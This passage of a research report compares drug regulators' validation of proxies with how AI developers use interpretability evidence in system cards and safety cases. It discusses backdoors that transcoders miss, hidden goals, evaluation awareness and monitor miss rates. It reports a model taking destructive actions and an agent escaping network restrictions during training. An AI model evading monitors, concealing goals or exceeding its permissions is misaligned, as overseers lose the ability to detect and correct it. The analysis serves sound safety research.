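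The draft distinguishes validation from qualification. *Validation* establishes a tool's accuracy, reliability and relevance for a particular context of use. *Qualification* is a formal decision that people can rely on a specific interpretation of the tool's results in that context. Once the FDA has qualified a tool, any company can use it for the stated purpose without justifying that use again. In December 2025 the agency qualified its first AI-based tool, AIM-NASH, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials for one kind of fatty liver disease. The qualification doesn't cover diagnosing patients in a clinic or scoring biopsies for another disease.

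The context also determines how accurate the tool has to be. A liver test that misses 30% of toxic drugs might still be good enough to help choose which of five similar compounds to develop, since the chosen one will go through more tests. But a clean result from that test would be a poor reason to stop monitoring patients' livers during a trial. In its comments on the draft, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR 2026) agrees that context of use is fundamental but wants the FDA to define it more clearly.

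Surprisingly, the draft allows a company to submit data from a method that nobody has validated, if the method addresses a specific concern about the drug. The reviewers then weigh the result alongside everything else they know. This is sensible when a company is explaining why a side effect in rats is irrelevant to people, but it leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgement.

### Scoring animal models

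Researchers have also tried to make the choice of animal more systematic. In 2019, Guilherme Ferreira and colleagues published the Framework to Identify Models of Disease (FIMD), a questionnaire for comparing models of the same disease. It covers eight areas: epidemiology, symptoms and natural history, genetics, biochemistry, cause, tissue changes, response to drugs, and endpoints. By default, the areas count equally toward a total score out of 100, and a chart shows each model's scores across them.

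The profile of scores across areas is more useful than the total. A mouse with full marks in seven areas and none for its response to drugs would score 87.5, although it would be almost useless for choosing a drug. LaFollette and Shanks argued that one relevant difference can invalidate the inference, and adding up similarities hides such a difference. An earlier scheme by Frank Sams-Dodd gives points for using a species close to humans, which would have favoured the macaques that failed to reveal the danger of TGN1412.

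Still, to fill in a FIMD questionnaire, researchers have to find out whether anyone has tested a model with drugs that failed in patients as well as drugs that worked. If nobody has, they know which experiment to do next. Researchers can use a framework like this to compare animal models and find gaps in the evidence, but a high score doesn't show that the best available model is good enough.

### The move to non-animal methods

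Efforts to replace animal testing began well before 2025. The EU completed its ban on selling animal-tested cosmetics in 2013, and in 2022 the US Congress made clear that companies can use non-animal methods to support a first human trial. The FDA went further in its April 2025 roadmap, which aims to make animal studies "the exception rather than the norm" in safety testing before human trials within three to five years. The agency began with monoclonal antibodies, a class of drugs that are often especially unsuitable for testing in animals because the animals' immune systems attack the human antibody.

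The FDA calls the replacements *new approach methodologies* (NAMs). They include organs-on-chips, other tests on human cells, and computer models. The roadmap's case for them starts with the figure that over 90% of drugs that appear safe and effective in animals never win approval. Like the 5% figure from Ineichen and colleagues, this doesn't measure how often the animal tests gave wrong predictions or show that using a NAM would have led to better choices of drugs.

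The first large practical change was a December 2025 draft guidance on antibodies. According to the FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), the draft would let companies skip six-month toxicity studies in primates if they supplement a three-month study with an assessment of all the evidence about the drug's risks. A typical antibody programme uses 144 primates, which can cost up to $50,000 each. The agency's draft on validating NAMs followed in March 2026.

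In September 2026 the FDA (2026) replaced "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations through a direct final rule, a procedure for changes expected to be uncontroversial. The rule neither bans animal studies nor changes the standard of evidence. It already does much of what the FDA Modernization Act 3.0 would require, since that bill would order the agency to make the same replacement within a year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House passed the bill on 20 July, according to Ripon Advance's *House advances Carter's bipartisan bill to reduce animal testing in drug development* (2026). At the end of September it was still nearing final passage, according to *FDA Proposes Long-Awaited Drug Testing Update* by the campaign group Species Unite.

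Latham & Watkins' *FDA and NIH Announce Initiatives to Reduce Animal Testing* notes that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the underlying research, announced a new office for human-based methods in April 2025. In July, the NIH said it would stop issuing calls for proposals open only to animal studies. In August, it signed an agreement with the FDA to develop and validate NAMs together, so that researchers don't spend years on a method that regulators then reject.

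European regulators have also been moving away from animal tests. The European Commission promised in 2023 to draw up a roadmap for ending them in chemical safety assessment, and planned to publish it in early 2026. The EMA lets companies submit NAM data alongside their ordinary evidence. It does not use those data in its decision about the drug, but they give it a record of how the two kinds of evidence compare.

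The UK government's strategy of November 2025 gives more specific dates. The government aims to end regulatory animal tests for skin and eye irritation and skin sensitisation by the end of 2026, and the use of mice to test the strength of botulinum toxin by the end of 2027. By 2030, it plans to reduce, but not end, studies of how drugs move through the bodies of dogs and primates. This order makes sense because cultured human skin is a much better substitute for skin than any present combination of chips is for a whole animal.

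The FDA's own progress report acknowledges that validated alternatives exist for skin sensitisation and for impurities that cause mutations, but not for harm to a developing fetus or from long-term use. The report marks most of the roadmap's goals as "achieved" or "exceeded", but it lists mostly guidance documents, databases and agreements. The tracking systems the FDA plans next will measure how many animals companies use. They won't show whether the new methods protect volunteers as well as the old ones did, which the roadmap had proposed to monitor.

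### Judging a new proxy against an imperfect one

The obvious way to validate a NAM is to see whether it agrees with the animal test it would replace. But this treats the animal's mistakes as correct answers. Take 1,000 drugs, 200 of them toxic in people, and an animal test with the accuracy that Monticello and colleagues found, a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 84%:

| | Toxic in people | Not toxic in people | Total |
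|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic in animals | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| Not toxic in animals | 104 | 672 | 776 |

A perfect human-cell test would flag exactly the 200 drugs that are toxic in people. If it were scored against the animal results, it would seem to detect only 96 of the 224 drugs that were toxic in animals, or 43%, and to raise 104 false alarms. A test that reproduced the animal results exactly, including their errors, would score 100%.

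Both tests therefore have to be scored against the human outcome. The FDA's draft asks for a comparison of this kind where an established method exists, and a NAM has to characterise risk at least as well as that method. Skin sensitisation was a good place to start because researchers had results from patch tests on people. They also understood how a chemical binds to skin proteins and goes on to cause an allergic reaction, so they could build a test for each main step. Combinations of these tests predicted human reactions about as well as the standard mouse test, or better.

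Most serious toxicities lack such a clean human reference. The FDA's roadmap cites a study of 27 drugs in which a liver-on-a-chip correctly identified 87% of those that had injured patients' livers and raised no false alarms. This is promising, but the comparison is unfair to animal studies, because the test set leaves out the toxic drugs that they had already kept from reaching patients. The chip might miss some of those.

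The FDA states on its website that validated NAMs have outperformed unvalidated animal models. This claim has a similar problem, because it compares the new methods that did well in testing with animal models that nobody has tested in the same way.

When human results are missing, statisticians can sometimes estimate the accuracy of two imperfect tests from the tests' results alone. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to do this with two groups of cases that have different rates of the condition. The proportions of the four possible pairs of results give three independent numbers in each group. The six numbers from both groups match the six unknowns, which are the two rates and each test's sensitivity and specificity. The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both groups and that the two tests make their mistakes independently. If a chip and a mouse both miss immune reactions,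 their agreement will make both look more accurate than they are.

The FDA's roadmap proposes testing new drugs in animals and with new approach methodologies (NAMs) in parallel, then comparing the predictions from both with what happens in clinical trials and after approval. This is the strongest design available because the predictions come before the human results. But it will lack human results for the drugs that companies drop, as the older toxicity records do, so each method's false alarms will be hard to count.

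## When a proxy finding can support a safety claim about a deployed model

Before the FDA qualifies a tool, a company has to state which decision the tool will support. Nobody requires this of AI developers, who decide for themselves what an interpretability result can justify. Since 2025 some of them have cited such results in the documents they publish with a model. How good the evidence has to be depends on the claim.

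### Four claims and the evidence each needs

| Claim about the model | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Models of its kind can contain a certain mechanism | A language model can find a capital by first identifying the state | One clear case in any similar model |
| It used the mechanism on one prompt | Haiku went through Texas to reach "Austin" | An intervention on that model, on that prompt |
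| It uses the mechanism across the inputs it meets in deployment | Haiku normally finds capitals this way | Interventions on a representative sample of those inputs |
| It has no dangerous mechanism of a certain kind | Haiku has no hidden goal | A search that would probably have found one |

A proxy alone can establish that a mechanism is possible. If researchers train a model to hide a goal from its users and it does so, then language models can hide goals. The result gives no estimate of how likely a particular commercial model is to hide one.

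The claim that Haiku represented Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin" has to be tested on Haiku itself, for example by swapping its representation of Texas for one of California, which made it answer "Sacramento". The replacement model supplied the hypothesis, and its errors elsewhere matter little once Haiku has behaved as the hypothesis predicted.

To show that Haiku *normally* finds capitals this way, researchers would have to sample its real inputs. Suppose they draw 300 relevant prompts at random from ordinary use, intervene on each, and find the mechanism at work every time. If the true share were 99%, they would get this result about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$), so they could be fairly confident that the share is at least 99%. With a billion relevant prompts a day, the mechanism could still be absent in as many as ten million of them.

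They would also have to count the prompts on which their method fails. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, they would need about 1,200 prompts to get 300 satisfying graphs, and the model might be doing something different on the other 900. A random sample would also contain few of the prompts that attackers write.

### Why absence is the hardest claim

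One successful intervention can show that a mechanism is present, even if the proxy explains little else about the model. To show that a dangerous mechanism is absent, researchers need to know what the proxy leaves out.

The part of a model's computation that a surrogate misses can be small and still contain the mechanism. Suppose a backdoor is active on one token in ten million, and a transcoder misses it, with an error on that token as large as the MLP's whole output. If that output is of ordinary size, the average normalised error rises by 0.0000001. The error of Haiku's cross-layer transcoder was 0.217, so nobody would notice the increase. Training would put almost no pressure on the transcoder to represent the backdoor, and none if the trigger never appeared in the training text.

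If the prompt contained the trigger, the error terms of a local replacement model would reproduce the backdoor's effect, and the graph would show a large error node that might make an auditor suspicious. On any other prompt, the backdoor would be inactive and the graph would not reveal it.

A search that finds nothing is therefore worth only as much as its chance of finding something. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a tool that raises a false alarm on 10% of clean models. If the tool detects 58% of hidden goals, a clean result lowers the auditor's estimate to

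$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.42}{0.10 \times 0.42 + 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 4.9\%.$$

If it detects only 10.8%, a clean result lowers the estimate to 9.9%, which barely justifies the effort. The 10% figures are invented, but the best tool did have a 58% success rate on the AuditBench models, and the activation oracle had a 10.8% success rate on the Lottery study's most realistic models.

### What a replacement score of 0.61 leaves open

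Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" had a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output traces back through the graph to something the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

This doesn't mean that the explanation has a 39% chance of being wrong. It doesn't even show how much the errors contributed to the answer, because the score ignores signs. Here are two invented graphs in which features and errors act directly on the output and the features get all their input from the prompt:

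| Effect of features | Effect of errors | Replacement score | Errors' share of the net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.61 | +0.20 and −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.01 of 0.62, or 2% |
| +0.31 and −0.30 | +0.39 | 0.61 | 0.39 of 0.40, or 98% |

The features explain the answer in the first graph because the errors nearly cancel, while the errors determine it in the second because the features nearly cancel. Researchers can tell which case they have from the signs of the contributions, which are recorded in the graph. They can also remove the error terms and check whether the local replacement model still gives the same answer.

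The 0.39 is not the fraction of the model's computation that nobody understands, because the graph leaves out the computation that determines which words the model attends to. The unexplained share could well be larger than 39%. The score also comes from one prompt in a small research model, so it can't be applied to Haiku or to a longer conversation.

A gap of 0.39 is tolerable for a claim about how the model arrived at "telephone", as long as interventions on the original model succeed. It is a bigger problem for an auditor who wants to report that a model wasn't deceiving anyone on some prompt. Finding no deception feature in the graph is weak evidence when more than a third of the influence comes from parts of the graph that contain no features.

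### Interpretability in system cards

A *system card* is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities and safety test results. In its system cards, Anthropic has used interpretability largely to study *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

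In September 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 connected with recognising a test, and misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. They ran this experiment on the model that people would use, and the result made the behavioural tests look somewhat less reassuring.

In April 2026, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to study Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, reports that they trained it on a single layer about two thirds of the way through the network, using a snapshot from late in the model's training. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Another summary, *claude mythos alignment welfare system card* (2026), reports that in about 29% of the behavioural test transcripts, the model privately considered that it might be in a test but didn't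 mention it. Anthropic judged this rate low enough, given its other evidence, to remain confident in the results. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that the researchers also suppressed the model's representations of being tested to see whether its behaviour changed.

For Claude Opus 4.7, researchers started from features for preset concepts, including deception and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly). They sampled transcripts during training, selected those where a feature's activation was above its 99th percentile, and read them in clusters. This is a sensible way to find problems worth investigating, but a percentile only ranks the transcripts, and the procedure can't flag a mechanism that none of the preset concepts covers.

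Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware" at the time that these actions were transgressive. The transcripts show the actions, but the awareness is harder to establish because a feature for rule-breaking could be active whether the model was weighing the rule or only representing what was happening. Suppressing the feature and counting how often the model still took such actions would show whether the feature affects the decision, but not whether "aware" is the right word.

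Two interpretability methods sometimes support the same conclusion. Šekrst and Geld report a case in which a model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its own earlier answer. Natural language autoencoders described the model as relying on a stored answer, and attribution graphs confirmed this, which is decent evidence about that one transcript.

In nearly all these examples, the researchers reported finding something worrying. Interpretability is better suited to finding problems than to ruling them out, because a positive finding doesn't depend on how much else the tools missed.

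### Risk reports and safety cases

Reassurance needs a longer argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the claim that severe misalignment which is pervasive in a model and still unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it:

- experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely;
- experience with adversarially designed training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely;
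- it is somewhat unlikely that the training actually used produced it;
- it is unlikely given the alignment assessment.

Interpretability is used mainly in the alignment assessment, alongside behavioural tests. The claim about adversarially designed training is also an inference from a proxy, because its evidence comes from models trained differently from the ones it describes.

None of the four lines of evidence is strong enough to support the conclusion alone, so their combined strength depends heavily on whether they are independent. Suppose the chance of such misalignment was initially 10%, and each line of evidence alone would divide the odds by three. Four independent lines would divide the odds by 81, bringing the chance down to about 0.14%. If all four depended on the same assumption, such as that the models hadn't recognised the tests, together they might be little stronger than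 one, which would leave the chance near 3.6%. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the rating changed because of the models' behavior rather than a discovery about their internals.

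A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, long used in aviation and nuclear power. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It said that matching the rigour of those industries is difficult because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI was still working on a framework for them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. A model must pass this review before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

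The evidence for these reviews doesn't seem to come from inside the models. A detailed Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes containment, behavioural tests, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. The tests include replaying records of work with OpenAI's coding tool to see how a new model would act. OpenAI also assesses how easy a model is to monitor, for example whether its written reasoning states an intention to cheat. But written reasoning is also output, and Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which models often kept the same answer after researchers cut their reasoning short or put errors into it.

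This could change. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that will evaluate the company's monitoring and the alignment of its models. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability.

In a 2025 paper, Google DeepMind researchers argued that a model that fails tests of stealth and situational awareness couldn't do serious harm by scheming, whatever hidden goals it has. This argument doesn't require finding a mechanism or ruling one out, but it no longer applies once models pass the tests.

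### Six criteria

This report draws the following criteria from the practice of drug regulators, the experiments on replacement models and the criticisms of both. No source sets them out together.

- *A stated context of use.* The developer says which model, which claim and which decision the finding is meant to support.
- *A test on the original.* Researchers change something in the deployed model and check a prediction that could have failed. Šekrst and Geld call this independence: the check must be able to refute the explanation.
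- *Fidelity on deployment-like inputs.* Researchers measure the proxy's agreement with the target on the long, messy and sometimes hostile inputs that the target will really meet.
- *Agreement between independent methods.* The methods should be likely to fail in different ways. Two dictionaries trained with the same sparsity penalty are a poor pair.
- *A known miss rate on realistic planted cases.* The planted behaviours should come from several kinds of training, including the most realistic available.
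- *Revalidation when the model changes.* Further training can alter the activations that a tool learned to read, so researchers have to measure its accuracy again.

The standard should also be higher when a mistake would be more serious, as Šekrst and Geld argue. Someone who just wants to know where to look next can use a tool with a high error rate, as long as the rate is known. For an audit, Šekrst and Geld want each explanation to pass an intervention test before it enters the record. They also propose reporting how often a tool's checkable statements are false, and treating that rate as a minimum for the statements nobody can check. Those statements, such as ones about a model's goals, could be false much more often.

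A claim that a mechanism is possible requires little more than a statement of what the proxy is being used for. A claim about the original model's behavior on one prompt also requires a test on that model, and a claim about its behavior in deployment requires evidence that the proxy matches it on the relevant inputs. A claim that the original model lacks a mechanism or behavior must meet all six requirements, and the most important is the rate at which the proxy study misses things that are present in the original.

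### One published claim against the criteria

Claude Mythos 5.2's system card contains a claim specific enough to apply this to. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic reached it. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

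The context of use is only partly clear. Readers are presumably meant to adjust their confidence in the alignment assessment, but it is unclear by how much. cheema finds little or no estimate of the direction or size of evaluation awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The 29% figure for Mythos Preview can't serve as a benchmark, because it is the share of transcripts in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected a choice.

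The more often a model suspects a test, the more an audit can understate its misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of audits, and only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects one in 43% of audits, it misbehaves in about 1.8% of the rest (0.01/0.57). If it suspects one in 90%, it misbehaves in 10% of the rest, which might be closer to its behaviour in deployment than the overall 1%.

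The claim has been only partly tested on Mythos 5.2 itself. The tools read the model's own activations, which is better than studying another model, but the connection between the internal state and the choice is a judge's interpretation. Researchers could test that connection by suppressing the state in a sample of the high-scoring transcripts and seeing whether the model chooses differently.

Audit transcripts are the right inputs for measuring how often a model recognises an audit. To draw conclusions about deployment, researchers also need to score ordinary conversations in the same way and compare the rates. If 30% of ordinary conversations also scored 6 or more, the pipeline would mostly be detecting something other than test recognition. Agreement with an independent method would also help, but a second language model reading the same tool's output would not be independent.

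Without a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, nobody can convert the 43% into an estimate of how often the state really occurred. If the pipeline detects a fraction $s$ of the true cases and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the others, the true rate is

$$t = \frac{0.43 - f}{s - f}.$$

The true rate is 66% if $s = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$, but 22% if $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$. Researchers could estimate $s$ and $f$ using models trained to recognise some tests and not others.

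Anthropic does best on revalidation because it has scored several successive models. The rise from 32% to 43% suggests a real trend, unless the tools became better at detecting the state or more likely to mistake other things for it.

The finding is good evidence that something in Mythos 5.2 responds to being tested, and fairly good evidence that this happens more than in earlier models. It doesn't show how the model would behave if it never suspected a test. The other 57% of transcripts may also involve evaluation awareness, because a score of 2 to 5 covers weak evidence of it and cases where it was present but had no visible effect.

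### One layer among several

OpenAI stacks safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, and most developers who use interpretability treat it as one such safeguard. An incident on 20 September 2026 shows the benefit and limits of this approach. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training got round OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it then took two and a half hours to stop the job.

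On this view, an interpretability tool with a 40% miss rate is still worth having if it catches some things the other layers don't, but developers rarely know whether it does. A model that recognises tests could weaken the behavioural evaluations and the internal measurements at once, because researchers often make both on the same transcripts. A weak layer can also do harm if it makes people more willing to release a model. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability.

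### Proof on practical tasks

A more demanding view is that a method should do something useful better than simpler methods can. Barez and colleagues call this "pragmatic", and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly describes the current frontier as finding scalable techniques that beat black-box baselines at identifying and fixing flaws. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in this direction during 2025, after finding that simple linear classifiers trained on raw activations recognised harmful requests in unfamiliar kinds of prompt better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features.

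That result would have been hard to get from reconstruction scores, and it kept people from relying on the more elegant tool. AuditBench was similarly useful because the best-performing tool there did not use the model's internals.

A practical task is also a proxy. Finding planted quirks shows only that a method works on planted quirks, much as the forced swim test was validated on antidepressants that already worked. There are no confirmed natural cases of the failures people fear most, such as a capable model deliberately concealing a goal, so methods can't be tested on them. Practical tasks are still valuable for ruling methods out, because a method that loses to a simple baseline on easy cases probably won't do better on hard ones. If a method wins, researchers still have to show that its success carries over.

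### Faithful explanation as a stronger ground

Others think that only a faithful account of the mechanism could support the strongest safety claims. Two models can behave identically in every test even if one has a goal that the tests never brought out, so test results can't distinguish them. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) applies this argument to regulation. It also explains why containing a model can't replace mechanistic evidence. Control measures limit the risk as long as the deployment protocol holds, whereas a limit based on mechanistic evidence depends on the model having a certain property.

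The limits of current behavioural testing strengthen the case. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company aimed to have interpretability that can reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

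*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* also states the best objection to its own position. A probe can give reproducible results, and a circuit can respond to interventions as predicted, even when neither captures the part of the model that matters for safety. Standardised mechanistic evidence might then be as fragile as behavioural evidence while looking more scientific. In the XOR network, for example, suppressing the transcoder's feature changed the answer exactly as a false graph predicted.

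One response is to train models that people can read without a transcoder. OpenAI researchers did this in 2025 by forcing most of a network's weights to zero, which left circuits small enough to trace by hand. This removes the need for a replacement model, but the readable networks were small, so anyone using them to draw conclusions about a commercial model still has to show that it works the same way.

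The paper proposes a pilot to find out whether mechanistic evidence can be made reproducible enough. If it can't, the paper recommends that regulators narrow the claims they ask developers to support, instead of accepting weaker evidence for the same claims. A developer might then have to show that a named tool, with a published miss rate, found no sign of one specified behaviour, which is a much weaker claim than that the model is safe.
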